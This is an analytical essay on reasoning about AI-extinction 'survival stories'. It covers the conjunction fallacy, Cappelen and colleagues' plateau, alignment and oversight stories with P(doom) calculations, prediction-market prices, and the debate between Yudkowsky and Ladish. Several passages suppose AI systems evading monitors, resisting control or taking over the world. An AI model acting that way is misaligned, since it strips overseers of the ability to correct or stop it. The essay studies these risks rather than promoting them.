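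People seem more likely to judge two details together more probable than one alone when the details are causally connected. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question was about two unrelated men, one over 55 and the other with the heart attack, only 29% of 90 students made the mistake. Survival stories are chains of causes, so people are most likely to make this mistake with stories of that kind.

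Some critics blamed the wording, since people might understand "and" in more than one way. Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman tested this explanation together in 2001. Researchers later registered a plan to repeat their experiment, then ran it with 1,032 participants. They found no support for the explanation about wording. They found the fallacy for Linda but not for a second character, James, so the effect depends partly on the description.

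In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applies the Istanbul result to futurists and asks how many details they add to their predictions. A reader pointed out that the result doesn't show which of the two estimates is wrong. Perhaps 0.47% was reasonable, and the forecasters who gave 0.14% hadn't thought of Poland. Similarly, writing a survival story might remind a planner of a real route to survival that they had overlooked. But a story that corrects a low estimate feels the same to its writer as one that inflates a good estimate.

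Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen. They warned against using scenarios to judge how likely it is, partly because people underestimate how many ways a plan can fail. If a plan has seven steps and each has a 90% chance of working, it will fail slightly more often than it succeeds. Success is easier to imagine because it happens in only one way, while each of the seven possible failures looks unlikely.

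### The effect of imagining success

Imagining an outcome, even without much detail, can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on this. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. Asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it made no further difference.

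Other researchers found similar effects in new settings, which is good evidence for the general idea, though not an exact replication of Carroll's experiments. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reviews many of these studies. In one, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have committed suicide or given money to the Peace Corps. They came to think the event they explained was more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. In another, people who explained why they might do well on a future anagram test became more confident that they would. In a third, people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it.

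Imagining an outcome can also change what people do. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, homeowners who were asked to imagine enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. A planner who imagines their project saving the world may likewise become keener to work on it.

Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) suggests why explaining or imagining an outcome makes people more confident in it. They temporarily assume the outcome is true and ask how well it fits what they know, which leads them to look for evidence that fits it and neglect the alternatives. If Koehler is right, any task that requires people to treat something as true will make them more confident in it. Backchaining begins by assuming that humanity survived, so it will make people more confident that humanity will survive.

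In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington studied how people explain an event when they treat it as having already happened. In the premortem, a popular exercise that uses this idea to counter overconfidence, people imagine that their project has failed and explain why. *Problems with Premortems* (2021), a conference poster, reports that the exercise did reduce overconfidence but also made people more inclined to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck and the weather.

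### Writing a story about one's own project

Nobody in these experiments had a career that depended on Carter or the football team, so we don't know how large the effect would be for someone writing about their own project. But caring about the answer seems unlikely to make them more objective. A sensible precaution is to estimate how likely the project is to matter before starting the story. If the estimate is higher afterwards, the planner should be able to name the fact or the route that raised it.

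A second precaution is to write a story in which the project goes as planned and doom happens anyway. In three experiments, Hirt and Markman asked some people to explain one outcome and others to explain two. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias, even when that outcome was not the opposite of the first, because it led people to think of further possibilities. The second outcome's plausibility also mattered, so an implausible story, such as one in which a meteorite destroys OpenBrain, probably wouldn't help.

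The premortem results suggest that one of these stories should be about the planner's own mistakes. For instance, the evaluator might write a test so easy that a dangerous system passes it, and OpenBrain then releases the system sooner than it would have without the test. An evaluator who thinks only of stubborn managers and bad luck will miss this story, even though it is the one they could do most about.

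Turner and Kokotajlo think the biggest risk of their method may be anchoring, which means holding on too tightly to one scenario. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), a report on the use of scenarios in policy, finds that anchoring is more likely when planners use only one scenario. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends judging each strategy in several plausible futures. Someone with a single project could check whether it would still help if AI advanced more slowly than expected, or if another company took the lead.

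The order in which people write their stories can matter too. Suppose a researcher has two equally good projects and writes a detailed story for the first. If the story inflates their estimate as much as the invasion of Poland raised the forecasters' estimates, the first project will look more than three times as promising as the second. Writing an equally detailed story for the second project would make the comparison fairer. It would also help to show both stories to someone with no stake in either project and ask which step they would challenge first.

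## What survival stories are there, and how likely are they?

Most survival stories fall into a few types. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), derive these types from a two-premise argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false.

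"AI Survival Stories" argues that each premise of the argument that AI will destroy humanity can fail in two main ways. AI might never become extremely powerful, either because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). If AI does become extremely powerful, humanity might survive because the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy it (alignment), or because people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight).

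The philosophers ask whether humanity will survive for the next few thousand years. They count extinction as a failure, along with a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years or a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. But they don't count a world governed by AI systems as a failure if people are still fairly free in their private lives. Many people who work backwards from survival would call that doom, since humanity would have permanently lost control over its future.

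### Barriers and bans

There are several reasons to expect a technical plateau. Intelligence may be a bundle of separate abilities rather than one quantity that can keep growing. Making language models larger might never teach them to plan, and developers might run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these problems with language models may hold AI back for decades, but probably not for millennia. They also doubt that doom requires superintelligence, because millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities might be enough if they ran much of the economy and controlled many weapons. To prevent doom, a plateau would therefore have to come fairly early.

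Up to September 2026, indices that combine AI systems' results on many tests showed no plateau. Progress could still hit a barrier at a higher level of capability, but each advance makes it less likely that such a barrier will come early enough to keep AI harmless.

A technical plateau would require little action from anyone, and safety researchers could turn to lesser harms such as misinformation. It also doesn't help a planner looking for a survival story in which their actions make a difference, because if nobody can build extremely powerful AI, humanity is safe from it whatever the planner does.

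A ban would need many people to act. It might forbid AGI and allow existing systems, though it would be hard to define the difference. Stricter versions would forbid machine learning or even programming languages. Governments could enforce a ban by treaty, as they do with chemical weapons, or by monitoring the scarce, specialized chips that companies use to train large models.

The philosophers see three obstacles. People disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Governments and companies want what powerful AI could give them. And even if they all thought the risk too great, each developer would still have a reason to continue, because it would keep much of the reward while everyone shared the risk, and stopping wouldn't stop its rivals.

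Public debate might overcome these obstacles, or AI systems might themselves persuade people to stop. The philosophers spend more time on whether an accident could lead to a ban. A small accident is likely but probably wouldn't lead to one, while an accident that killed half of humanity probably would but is much less likely. People would also have to see that AI had caused the accident and that engineers couldn't prevent the next one with a small fix. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, according to the philosophers, but governments haven't banned cars, which kill over a million people a year. The philosophers concede that none of their examples of learning from accidents has held back a technology for a thousand years.

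On September 25, 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, and on September 29, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Neither is a ban, but the dialogue might make it easier for the two countries to agree on one if their leaders came to want it. The accord does less to make this story likely, because a voluntary promise doesn't remove any company's reason to keep racing.

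### Harmless goals and reliable guards

Humanity can survive even if AI systems aren't good, as long as they have no reason to destroy it. For example, they might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave Earth to explore space.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would build such systems, or be content with them. Companies want AI workers that help them beat their competitors, so they will train systems to take sides in human conflicts. Even a system that cared only about mathematics would need energy and hardware that people also want, and it might resist being controlled. If a system left for space without hurting anyone, its makers would try to build another that stayed.

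This story calls for alignment research. It also gives people a reason to treat AI systems well, perhaps by giving them rights, because systems that people try to dominate may fight back. The philosophers also suggest investing in the space industry, so that humans and AI systems have less to compete over.

Oversight has to work on systems that are both powerful and hostile. The tools might include a lie detector that examines what a system internally represents as true, and a switch that shuts the system down. Each tool depends on something that can fail, such as the person meant to press the switch, and small risks add up over time. If oversight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing fatally each year, humanity would have a 98% chance of surviving twenty years, a 37% chance of surviving a thousand, and a 5% chance of surviving three thousand.

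The total risk could stay small if the yearly risk kept falling. If the risk were 1% in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the total would never reach 2%. AI systems might keep the risk falling by helping to improve safeguards. The philosophers expect the risk to rise and fall instead, because new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone has a safeguard against them. They also expect developers with good oversight to use it as an excuse to build more powerful systems.

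Much of this pessimism comes from the length of time they consider. Vendrov counts a delay of a few months as a success. By that standard, imperfect oversight could be very valuable, because it might hold for twenty years, which might give researchers enough time to solve alignment.

### From four stories to a number

The philosophers use the four stories to estimate P(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity. They treat each story as a layer of protection, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. They take the chance that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed, then multiply the four chances together. Someone who gives the layers chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% of working gets a P(doom) of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The table shows five sets of beliefs that the philosophers made up to illustrate the method.

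| Whose beliefs | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's confidence unjustified because every survival story faces difficulties. They conclude that P(doom) is significant, say at least 5%. Even someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of either kind of plateau must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of working to keep P(doom) at or below 5%.

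The paper also describes a person who gives each survival story a probability between 5% and 25%. That person's P(doom) lies between about 32% and 81%, although the paper gives the lower figure as 24%. The strong optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99% and the pessimist puts it at 34%, a difference of a factor of about three. The paper mistakenly gives this factor as 6,561, which is the ratio between their estimates of P(doom).

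The multiplication works only if each figure takes the earlier failures into account. The moderate optimist might think that oversight has a 50% chance of working in general, but only a 20% chance against misaligned systems, because they will try to evade it. That would raise P(doom) from 6.25% to 10%.

A 50% guess is not neutral either. Four stories at 50% each make survival 94% likely, and six make it 98% likely, so anyone who gives every story an even chance can become more optimistic just by dividing the same good futures into more stories.

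### What traders expect

Yudkowsky gives a similar warning in Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a prediction market where people bet play money on why AGI turned out well. He wrote most of the stories they can bet on. People tend to rate an outcome as more likely when someone lists many ways it could happen, and he points out that a happy ending isn't more likely just because he can think of fifteen.

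The prices are conditional on an okay outcome, so they don't show how likely one is. If the chance of an okay outcome were 30%, a story priced at 17% would have about a 5% chance of coming true. "Okay" also requires much more than survival. People alive now must escape death and other awful fates, and the future must have at least 20% of the value it could have had.

| Prices at | Training an AI to be kind just works | Alignment is easier than Yudkowsky predicts | AI does the alignment research | AI improves gradually enough to learn from mistakes | An AI's strange goals happen to suit humanity |
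|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, June 2025 | 23% | 8% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| Manifold, between July and November 2025 | 17% | 15% | 13% | 8% | 3% |
| Manifold, November 2025 | 17% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 1.5% |
| Manifold, December 2025 | 18% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 33% |
| Manifold, February 2026 | 19% | 9% | 9% | 18% | 1.3% |

In February 2026, traders gave a combined 37% to the two leading stories, both of which have alignment turning out to be manageable. They gave 16% to a good outcome for some reason not on the list, and a combined 9% to two stories in which humanity deliberately delays powerful AI.

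These prices are a poor guide even to what the traders believe. The price of the story about strange goals jumped from 1.5% to 33% within about three weeks and later fell to 1.3%. Traders commenting on Manifold had already complained that the prices were very easy to move. One of them added that several stories could be true at once, although their prices must add up to 100%. Another said that traders can't collect their winnings if they are dead. At most, the prices show that traders have consistently taken the simplest story, in which training an AI to be kind just works, more seriously than most of the others.

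### What governments do and what people build

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue for delaying the most advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that tries to prevent human extinction from AI. They sort futures by how governments respond to AI. In the future they favor, countries build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use it to halt work on the most advanced systems until researchers are confident that they can continue safely. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war as low in this future, and the risk of locking in something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship, as medium.

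Two researchers who want a halt consider the three other futures unacceptably dangerous. The US government might race to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide, with a high risk of war, dictatorship and losing control of the AI. Governments might leave AI mostly to companies, with a high risk of misuse and loss of control. Or countries might slow each other down by threatening to sabotage AI projects, with a low risk of misuse but a high risk of war. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and someone more hopeful about alignment would rate the futures differently.

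The halt is less ambitious than the philosophers' ban, since it might have to last decades but not thousands of years. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that it isn't a complete strategy, because someone still has to make powerful AI safe before the halt ends. Their story is therefore a cultural plateau at first and, if it goes well, later becomes an alignment story.

Traders give delay a low price, while Barnett and Scher think it is the most credible way to avoid extinction, but they are answering different questions. Traders are guessing what would explain a good outcome, including one that owed a lot to luck. Barnett and Scher are asking what governments should try to do, and a halt could be worth trying for even if it is unlikely.

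AI safety researchers also describe success stories that differ in the kind of AI people build. An AI might take over the world and run it according to human values. Its makers might instead use it for one decisive task, such as shutting down dangerous projects, and then have it wait for further instructions. AI systems might remain assistants that do what their users want and keep up with less safe competitors. Countries might agree to limit AI, and use modest systems to cure diseases while researchers take their time developing stronger ones. Or a company that is slightly ahead might use AI research assistants to extend its lead and then follow one of the other plans.

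Some stories need less planning and more luck. In one, the first AI systems with roughly human abilities turn out to be easy to align with simple precautions, such as having AI systems look for faults in one another. Safe systems could then greatly outnumber dangerous ones, and people could use them to study alignment, repair security flaws or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments act. This could happen even if companies and regulators made many mistakes.

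This story fails if AI moves too quickly from human ability to something far beyond it, if even human-level systems develop ambitious goals of their own, or if a few dangerous systems can do more damage than many safe ones can prevent. If the story is plausible, many modest improvements are worth making, including better security and clearer communication with regulators. Someone who expects doom unless there is a miracle may see little point in them.

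### What a planner learns from the type of story

A planner who knows which survival story an action belongs to can work out what the action has to achieve. Suppose a technique makes AI safe but halves its performance. It could succeed if countries have agreed to limit AI, because nobody would need the most powerful system, but it would probably fail if safe assistants have to compete with unsafe ones.

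A planner can also infer from the type of story what has already gone wrong. In the philosophers' scheme, oversight matters only if neither plateau has happened and alignment has failed. A monitoring tool that works only on systems that don't try to evade it therefore adds almost nothing to the oversight story, however well it performs in tests on cooperative systems.

An action that helps in one story can do harm in another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Since the city survives, nobody intervenes and development continues. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, there might have been a ban.

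They conclude that people who hope for a ban should work on turning accidents into bans. These people may also have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay after an accident over licensing rules that prevent one. But they don't argue for letting any particular accident happen, since the harm would be real and might not make a ban noticeably more likely. They also think a near-accident might be enough to cause a ban, so someone building the safety technology could help in both stories by making sure the public finds out what it prevented.

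We can also use the table of beliefs to calculate how much a gain in one layer would lower P(doom). For the alignment fan, raising alignment's chance from 50% to 60% would lower P(doom) from 21.6% to 17.3%, while raising the chance of a ban from 20% to 30% would lower it only to 18.9%. Ten extra points help more in the layer that already looks stronger because they remove a larger share of its remaining failures. The planner still has to ask which gain would be easier to achieve, and one person's work will usually add far less than one point to either layer.

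Even if a survival story is likely, the planner may have nothing to add to it. If training an AI to be kind just works, companies will probably do it anyway, and humanity will survive without the planner's help. An alignment researcher makes the difference only if alignment is too hard for the usual methods but easy enough to solve with the extra research, which could be much less likely than alignment working at all.

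## Should one plan only for the worlds that can still be saved?

If extra alignment research matters only when the problem is hard but solvable, a researcher might plan for that case and ignore the others. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI made a general argument of this kind in a talk at Effective Altruism Global in London on 20 May 2023. Alexander Saeri wrote up the talk from a recording as *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI* (2023), which Garfinkel skimmed and judged essentially accurate.

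Garfinkel divides the possible futures into three kinds. In a "bumper" scenario, humanity almost certainly avoids catastrophe whatever anyone does, like a bowling ball in a lane with bumpers along the gutters. In a "shipwreck" scenario, catastrophe is almost certain whatever anyone does. In a "tightrope" scenario, catastrophe could happen, but humanity can avoid it by being careful. Effort is wasted in the first two, so Garfinkel recommends planning for the third.

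### Why the middle matters most

Saeri's write-up advises people to plan as if they are in a tightrope scenario, however unlikely that is. Garfinkel's slides, *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI* (2023), claim only that tightrope scenarios deserve special attention "all else equal", and that people working on catastrophic risks should mostly condition on being in one, which means planning as if they are because the plan is useless otherwise.

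The cautious version is easier to defend. Someone who sees only a one in a million chance that we live in a world that can still be saved might do more good by buying mosquito nets, so the probability matters when they choose a cause, but it matters much less once they have chosen AI safety. Suppose the chance is 10%, and two projects would raise the odds of survival in such a world by 2 and 3 percentage points. Overall, they would raise the odds by 0.2 and 0.3 points. If the chance were 1% instead, the second project would still do 50% more good than the first, as long as neither has any effect in the other worlds.

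Conditioning on a tightrope world also assumes very little. Garfinkel separates the three kinds of world by how much protection humanity would need, which could come from safety knowledge, defenses such as monitoring, or constraints such as licensing. A little is enough in a bumper world, while what the slides call a "waterfall" world requires more than anyone could achieve. Everything in between is a tightrope world, which leaves room for many different companies, dates and technical problems. Even partial protection, such as safety standards that nobody enforces or tests that are only fairly reliable, could make the dangerous period shorter or less dangerous.

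A planner can still misjudge which worlds their actions could save. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* recommends planning for a range of possible worlds, including ones where AI systems turn out to be aligned by default. Worlds where powerful AI comes soon, improves suddenly and isn't aligned by default look "pretty doomed", and people who concentrate on them feel drawn to plans with serious downsides. People could still misuse an aligned system or go to war over it, so some work could matter even in a world that might look safe because AI is aligned by default.

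### Playing to one's outs

A card player who is about to lose faces a similar choice. Suppose her opponent will win next turn, and two of the forty cards left in her deck, called her outs, would win her the game at once. Since losing by less is still losing, she does better to keep whatever she needs to play an out, although she has only a one in twenty chance of drawing one.

Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) advises people who think humanity is losing to play to their outs, a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. In AI safety, an out is a possible development, perhaps unlikely, that would let humanity survive from a losing position. Nobody has a list of outs, so playing to them might mean spending most of one's time looking for them. Ladish suggests searching for alignment strategies that might work, for exceptionally talented researchers,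 and for policies that would give humanity more time.

Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. This is different from picking an unlikely scheme and acting as if it will work. Ladish distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. Someone who works on alignment while doubting that governments will cooperate is preparing one part of a plan that may never be complete.

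### "We are dead unless"

Ladish was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's post of April 1, 2022, widely known as "Death with Dignity". Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of surviving AI was so low that he wrote it as 0%, though he didn't mean exactly zero. A colleague later explained, with his approval, that the title and the last answer were jokes and the rest was sincere.

In the post, an imaginary questioner asks whether to act as if a clever scheme for saving the world will work, despite good arguments that it will fail. If those arguments are right, the questioner reasons, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky says no, partly because people rarely stop at one such assumption.

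Suppose a researcher decides that we are dead unless AI advances slowly, so she assumes that it will. Months later she notices that her technique needs the leading company's cooperation. She thinks we are dead without that too, so she assumes it. Next she assumes that the technique will work on much more powerful systems, and then that rival companies will copy it. Each step seems reasonable because it adds only one assumption to a world she already treats as real. But if the four assumptions are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 6.25%.

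Yudkowsky says that if this argument ever justified betting everything on improbable assumptions, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever". In his experience, people who reason this way usually don't notice how often they do it.

He also thinks the 50% estimates would be too high. AI is a new kind of technology, and he expects unforeseen problems to ruin most plans that look good. He gives perhaps a 50% chance to a plan that even he thinks is certain to work, and no chance to one that seems 40% likely to. Zero is too low to take literally, but planners tend to underestimate how many ways their plans can fail. If each of the researcher's assumptions had a 30% chance of holding rather than 50%, all four would hold less than 1% of the time.

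Yudkowsky's most basic objection is that humanity would survive in a different way. He imagines that something turns out better than expected, in a way nobody chose in advance, and that people who kept planning for the real world are ready to use it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about a great deal but accepts this point. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, someone who assumed it would be easy in one particular way will probably have picked the wrong way. If there are five equally likely ways, they will be wrong four times out of five.

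### What four assumptions cost

Suppose the researcher's specialized project would cut the risk of doom by 4 percentage points, but only if all four assumptions hold. A general project, such as training more safety researchers, would cut the risk by half a point in every world. If she considers only the world where her assumptions hold, the specialized project looks eight times as good. But there is only a 6.25% chance that they all hold, so the specialized project's expected reduction in risk is 0.25 points, half that of the general project.

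The answer changes easily. The table shows what happens to these invented numbers when one thing is different.

| What is different | Chance of the assumed world | Specialized project | General project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.25% | 0.25 points | 0.5 points |
| Three assumptions | 12.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Two assumptions | 25% | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Each assumption has a 60% chance | 13% | 0.52 points | 0.5 points |
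| The specialized project cuts risk by 10 points | 6.25% | 0.63 points | 0.5 points |
| The four assumptions hold or fail together | 50% | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| The general project helps only in the assumed world | 6.25% | 0.25 points | 0.03 points |

Raising the probability of each assumption from 50% to 60% makes the specialized project slightly better, and nobody can estimate the future of AI that precisely. It also matters whether the assumptions are independent. If slow progress would make companies cooperative and techniques easier to transfer, the four assumptions might nearly amount to one. Specialized projects therefore aren't necessarily bad, but the researcher has to multiply a project's value in the assumed world by the chance of that world, a step she skips when she treats that world as real.

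She can safely skip it in the last row, where nothing helps outside the assumed world. The chance of that world then reduces the value of both projects equally, and the specialized project is still eight times as good. This is why Garfinkel's advice works better than the researcher's. A tightrope world is by definition one where effort can matter, so someone who ignores all the other worlds loses almost nothing. "We are dead unless my technique works on more powerful systems" is a much stronger claim. The general project needs to cut the risk by only about 0.23 points outside the assumed world to match the specialized one, so the researcher has to be confident that nothing else would do even that much good there.

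A specialized project can also do harm when its assumptions fail. If this one raised the risk by 0.27 points in every world where they fail, the harm would cancel out the benefit. A reader of Ladish's post thought this was much of Yudkowsky's worry, especially if different people commit to different plans and each plan damages the others' chances. The danger is greatest when people use low odds to justify drastic acts.

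### Measuring progress in bits

Yudkowsky recommends judging a project by how much it improves humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of doom. A project that doubles them adds one bit, which Yudkowsky calls a bit of dignity. Doubling the odds from 1:99 to 2:99 raises the chance of survival from 1% to about 2%, while doubling them from 1:1 to 2:1 raises it from 50% to about 67%.

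| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |

The chance of survival plotted against its log odds forms an S-shaped graph, the logistic success curve. It is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 50%. Garfinkel's shipwreck and bumper worlds are at the flat ends, and his tightrope worlds are on the slope. Yudkowsky used the curve to decide how hard to work. He worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, burned himself out to some degree, and let himself ease off when the chance seemed much lower.

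On the flat part at the bottom of the curve, one bit adds little to the chance of survival, but several bits can add a lot. Seven one-bit projects would raise a 1% chance to 56%. The first would add 1 percentage point and the seventh 17, although each doubles the odds and they could be done in any order. Someone who judged each project alone, by the points it added to a 1% chance, might reject all of them.

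Measuring progress in bits can also help people who disagree about the overall danger to agree about a project. One commenter compared someone who puts the risk of doom at 20% with someone who puts it at 99%. After a great success in alignment research, the first might lower their estimate to 10% and the second to 98%. The first thinks the risk has halved and the second thinks it has barely changed, but in log odds both have moved by about one bit. Another commenter imagined two people opening a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning the first digit gives them 3.3 bits of progress, whether there are three dials or ten.

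This works only if a project adds about the same number of bits in every world. A digit of the lock's combination is correct however many dials there are, but a monitoring tool might add one bit if alignment is fairly hard and nothing if AI systems learn to evade it. The planner then still has to ask which worlds the tool helps in and how likely those worlds are.

### Is a bit always worth the same?

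Several commenters disputed log odds as a goal. One described a choice between a 0.5% chance of survival and a gamble equally likely to make that chance 0.1% or 1%. The gamble gives a 0.55% chance overall, so it is better for anyone who wants humanity to survive. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of about 0.32%, so someone maximizing average log odds would refuse it.

The same person would sometimes refuse to learn things. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.55%, and a study would reveal whether it is 0.1% or 1%. Learning the answer would lower the log odds on average, so they would avoid the study even if it were free and might show them what to work on.

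Ranking projects by log odds can also mislead someone who is unsure how bad the situation is. Suppose we are equally likely to be in a bleak world, where the chance of survival is 1%, or a hopeful one, where it is 50%. A project that adds three bits in the bleak world and nothing in the hopeful one adds 1.5 bits on average and raises the overall chance of survival by about 3 percentage points. A project that adds one bit in the hopeful world only adds just 0.5 bits on average but raises the overall chance by about 8 points. The tightrope argument favors the second project, which is the better choice here.

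A reply in the same discussion defended log odds by comparing humanity's chances with a gambler's money. A gambler who expects many more bets shouldn't risk everything on a 51% chance of doubling it, even though that bet makes money on average. If she takes it ten times, she has about a 0.1% chance of avoiding bankruptcy. Similarly, a plan that gambles all the remaining hope on one assumption gives up what later projects might have added. In this reply, log odds are a guide to small steps when the chance of survival is low and more steps are to come, while the final goal is still the highest chance of survival.

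The first commenter wasn't fully satisfied, because anyone who expects to keep gaining log odds should already include those gains in today's estimate and think survival more likely. Yudkowsky avoids this problem in his post by expecting losses as well. He predicts that a few projects will add a few bits, bad news will take more away, and everyone will then die. But the comparison with a gambler who has many more bets becomes weaker if later projects have no opportunities to use.

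A sensible compromise is to measure a project in bits of log odds when it works much the same way in every world, and in percentage points of survival when it doesn't. Yudkowsky's warning about stacked assumptions doesn't depend on log odds, since the example of the two projects used only ordinary percentages and the general project still raised the chance of survival more.

### Preparing for a surprise nobody can name

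It may be possible to prepare for a hopeful surprise without knowing what it will be. Yudkowsky's example was a machine-learning project staffed by trustworthy people who could run sizeable experiments without publishing them. He didn't know which discovery would save humanity, but he thought people would probably need such a team to make use of it. A colleague at MIRI suggested building skilled teams in advance, improving how clearly people think about AI, and working out which early evidence would show that a hopeful surprise was real. A commenter compared such preparation to tidying a program when you don't know where the bugs are.

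MIRI's leaders had become discouraged about their alignment research by 2022. Then ChatGPT came out and, somewhat to MIRI's surprise, policymakers began to discuss extinction from AI much more seriously. MIRI saw a "glimmer of hope" that governments might act, and made policy one of its main objectives in 2023. People who already understood the danger and could explain it were useful then, whatever they had been preparing for. This doesn't show that policy will save anyone, and Yudkowsky had written that getting people to listen was not the main problem.

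Preparing for the unexpected doesn't rule out long shots. The colleague at MIRI wanted more research that would probably fail but, if it succeeded, would help a great deal in the world we should expect. They contrasted this with research that is more likely to succeed but is useless unless the world turns out to be easier than expected, for example because the first powerful systems are safe by default. They thought nearly everyone working full time on alignment was doing the second kind, but that some effort should go into both.

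For a single researcher, the two kinds can be equally good bets. A technique with a 6.25% chance of working in the world we expect is as likely to succeed as one that is certain to work, but only in a world that has a 6.25% chance of being the real one. The two kinds differ when many people work at once. If a hundred researchers each try a different idea with an independent 6.25% chance of working, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and the others can then switch to it. If all hundred need the same fact about the world to be true, there is a 94% chance that they all fail. Few real ideas are fully independent, but this is a good reason to be more wary of a field where everyone relies on the same hopeful assumption than of a field full of long shots.

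### How many outs can anyone see?

A card player knows what is in her deck, but a commenter on Ladish's post objected that nobody knows this about the future, and that playing to the outs one can think of will feel just like playing to all of them. People might ruin many good chances without noticing. Another commenter noted that one of the outs may be that things are less bad than they look. In that case, a player who sacrifices everything to prepare for one card will lose, although ordinary careful play would have won.

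Whether it helps to plan only for the outs that people can name depends heavily on how much of humanity's chance of survival comes from them. Suppose that chance is 5%, with 1 percentage point from named outs and 4 from the rest. A plan that doubles the chance from the named outs adds 1 point. If it also removes a third of the chance from the other outs, it loses about 1.3 points and does more harm than good. If the named outs instead account for 4 of the 5 points, the same plan adds 4 points and loses about 0.3.

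Ladish replied that finding outs is hard but that humanity will probably lose without a map to victory. He expected that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people will have found outs and played to them. He also worried that too much criticism stops people from looking. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant pessimism about plans had hurt their own motivation. Other readers found it useful to accept that things would probably end badly, and one recommended mourning first and then thinking about outs while working. These are personal reports, so they don't show which attitude produces better work.

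### Where the two sides still disagree

The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Ladish considers the two strategies identical and objects mainly to a name that makes people think of the terminally ill. In another discussion, someone asked a pessimist why they worked on AI safety if the outcome was nearly certain. The pessimist replied that the worlds where survival depends on our choices are the ones where those choices matter. This is Garfinkel's argument, but the pessimist added that Earth may only look impossible to save. If so, a planner who discards every world that looks hopeless could discard one that can still be saved.

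They still disagree about how far anyone can say in advance what survival requires. Ladish's distinction between comfortable improbabilities and necessary steps depends on this. MIRI once published a plan that worked backwards from a good long-term future. MIRI expected humanity to need a stable period first, which would require a technology that ends the immediate danger. It thought this technology would most likely come from a cautious project with a lead in AGI. Christiano denies that any single act needs to be decisive, so he sees a step that MIRI considered necessary as one possibility among many. He thinks aligned AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by helping with alignment research, demonstrating the risk, and taking up opportunities that a dangerous system would have used to grow.

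Researchers also disagree about how much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier worlds. Christiano works on cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he thinks much of that chance comes from worlds where it doesn't. There are many separate ways for alignment to succeed, and he thinks we mostly don't know how hard the problem is. On that view, a project that helps only if alignment is moderately easy could be worth pursuing, though Yudkowsky would probably call it an escape from reality.

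The last disagreement is about whether people can concentrate on an unlikely win without forgetting that it is unlikely. Ladish thinks a good player can, but Yudkowsky thinks most people who try will forget. The experiments on imagined outcomes give Yudkowsky some support because people who treat something as true for a while tend to become more confident in it, but none followed anyone through years of work on one assumption. A planner can at least write down each assumption with its probability when they make it, and multiply the probabilities together before adding another.

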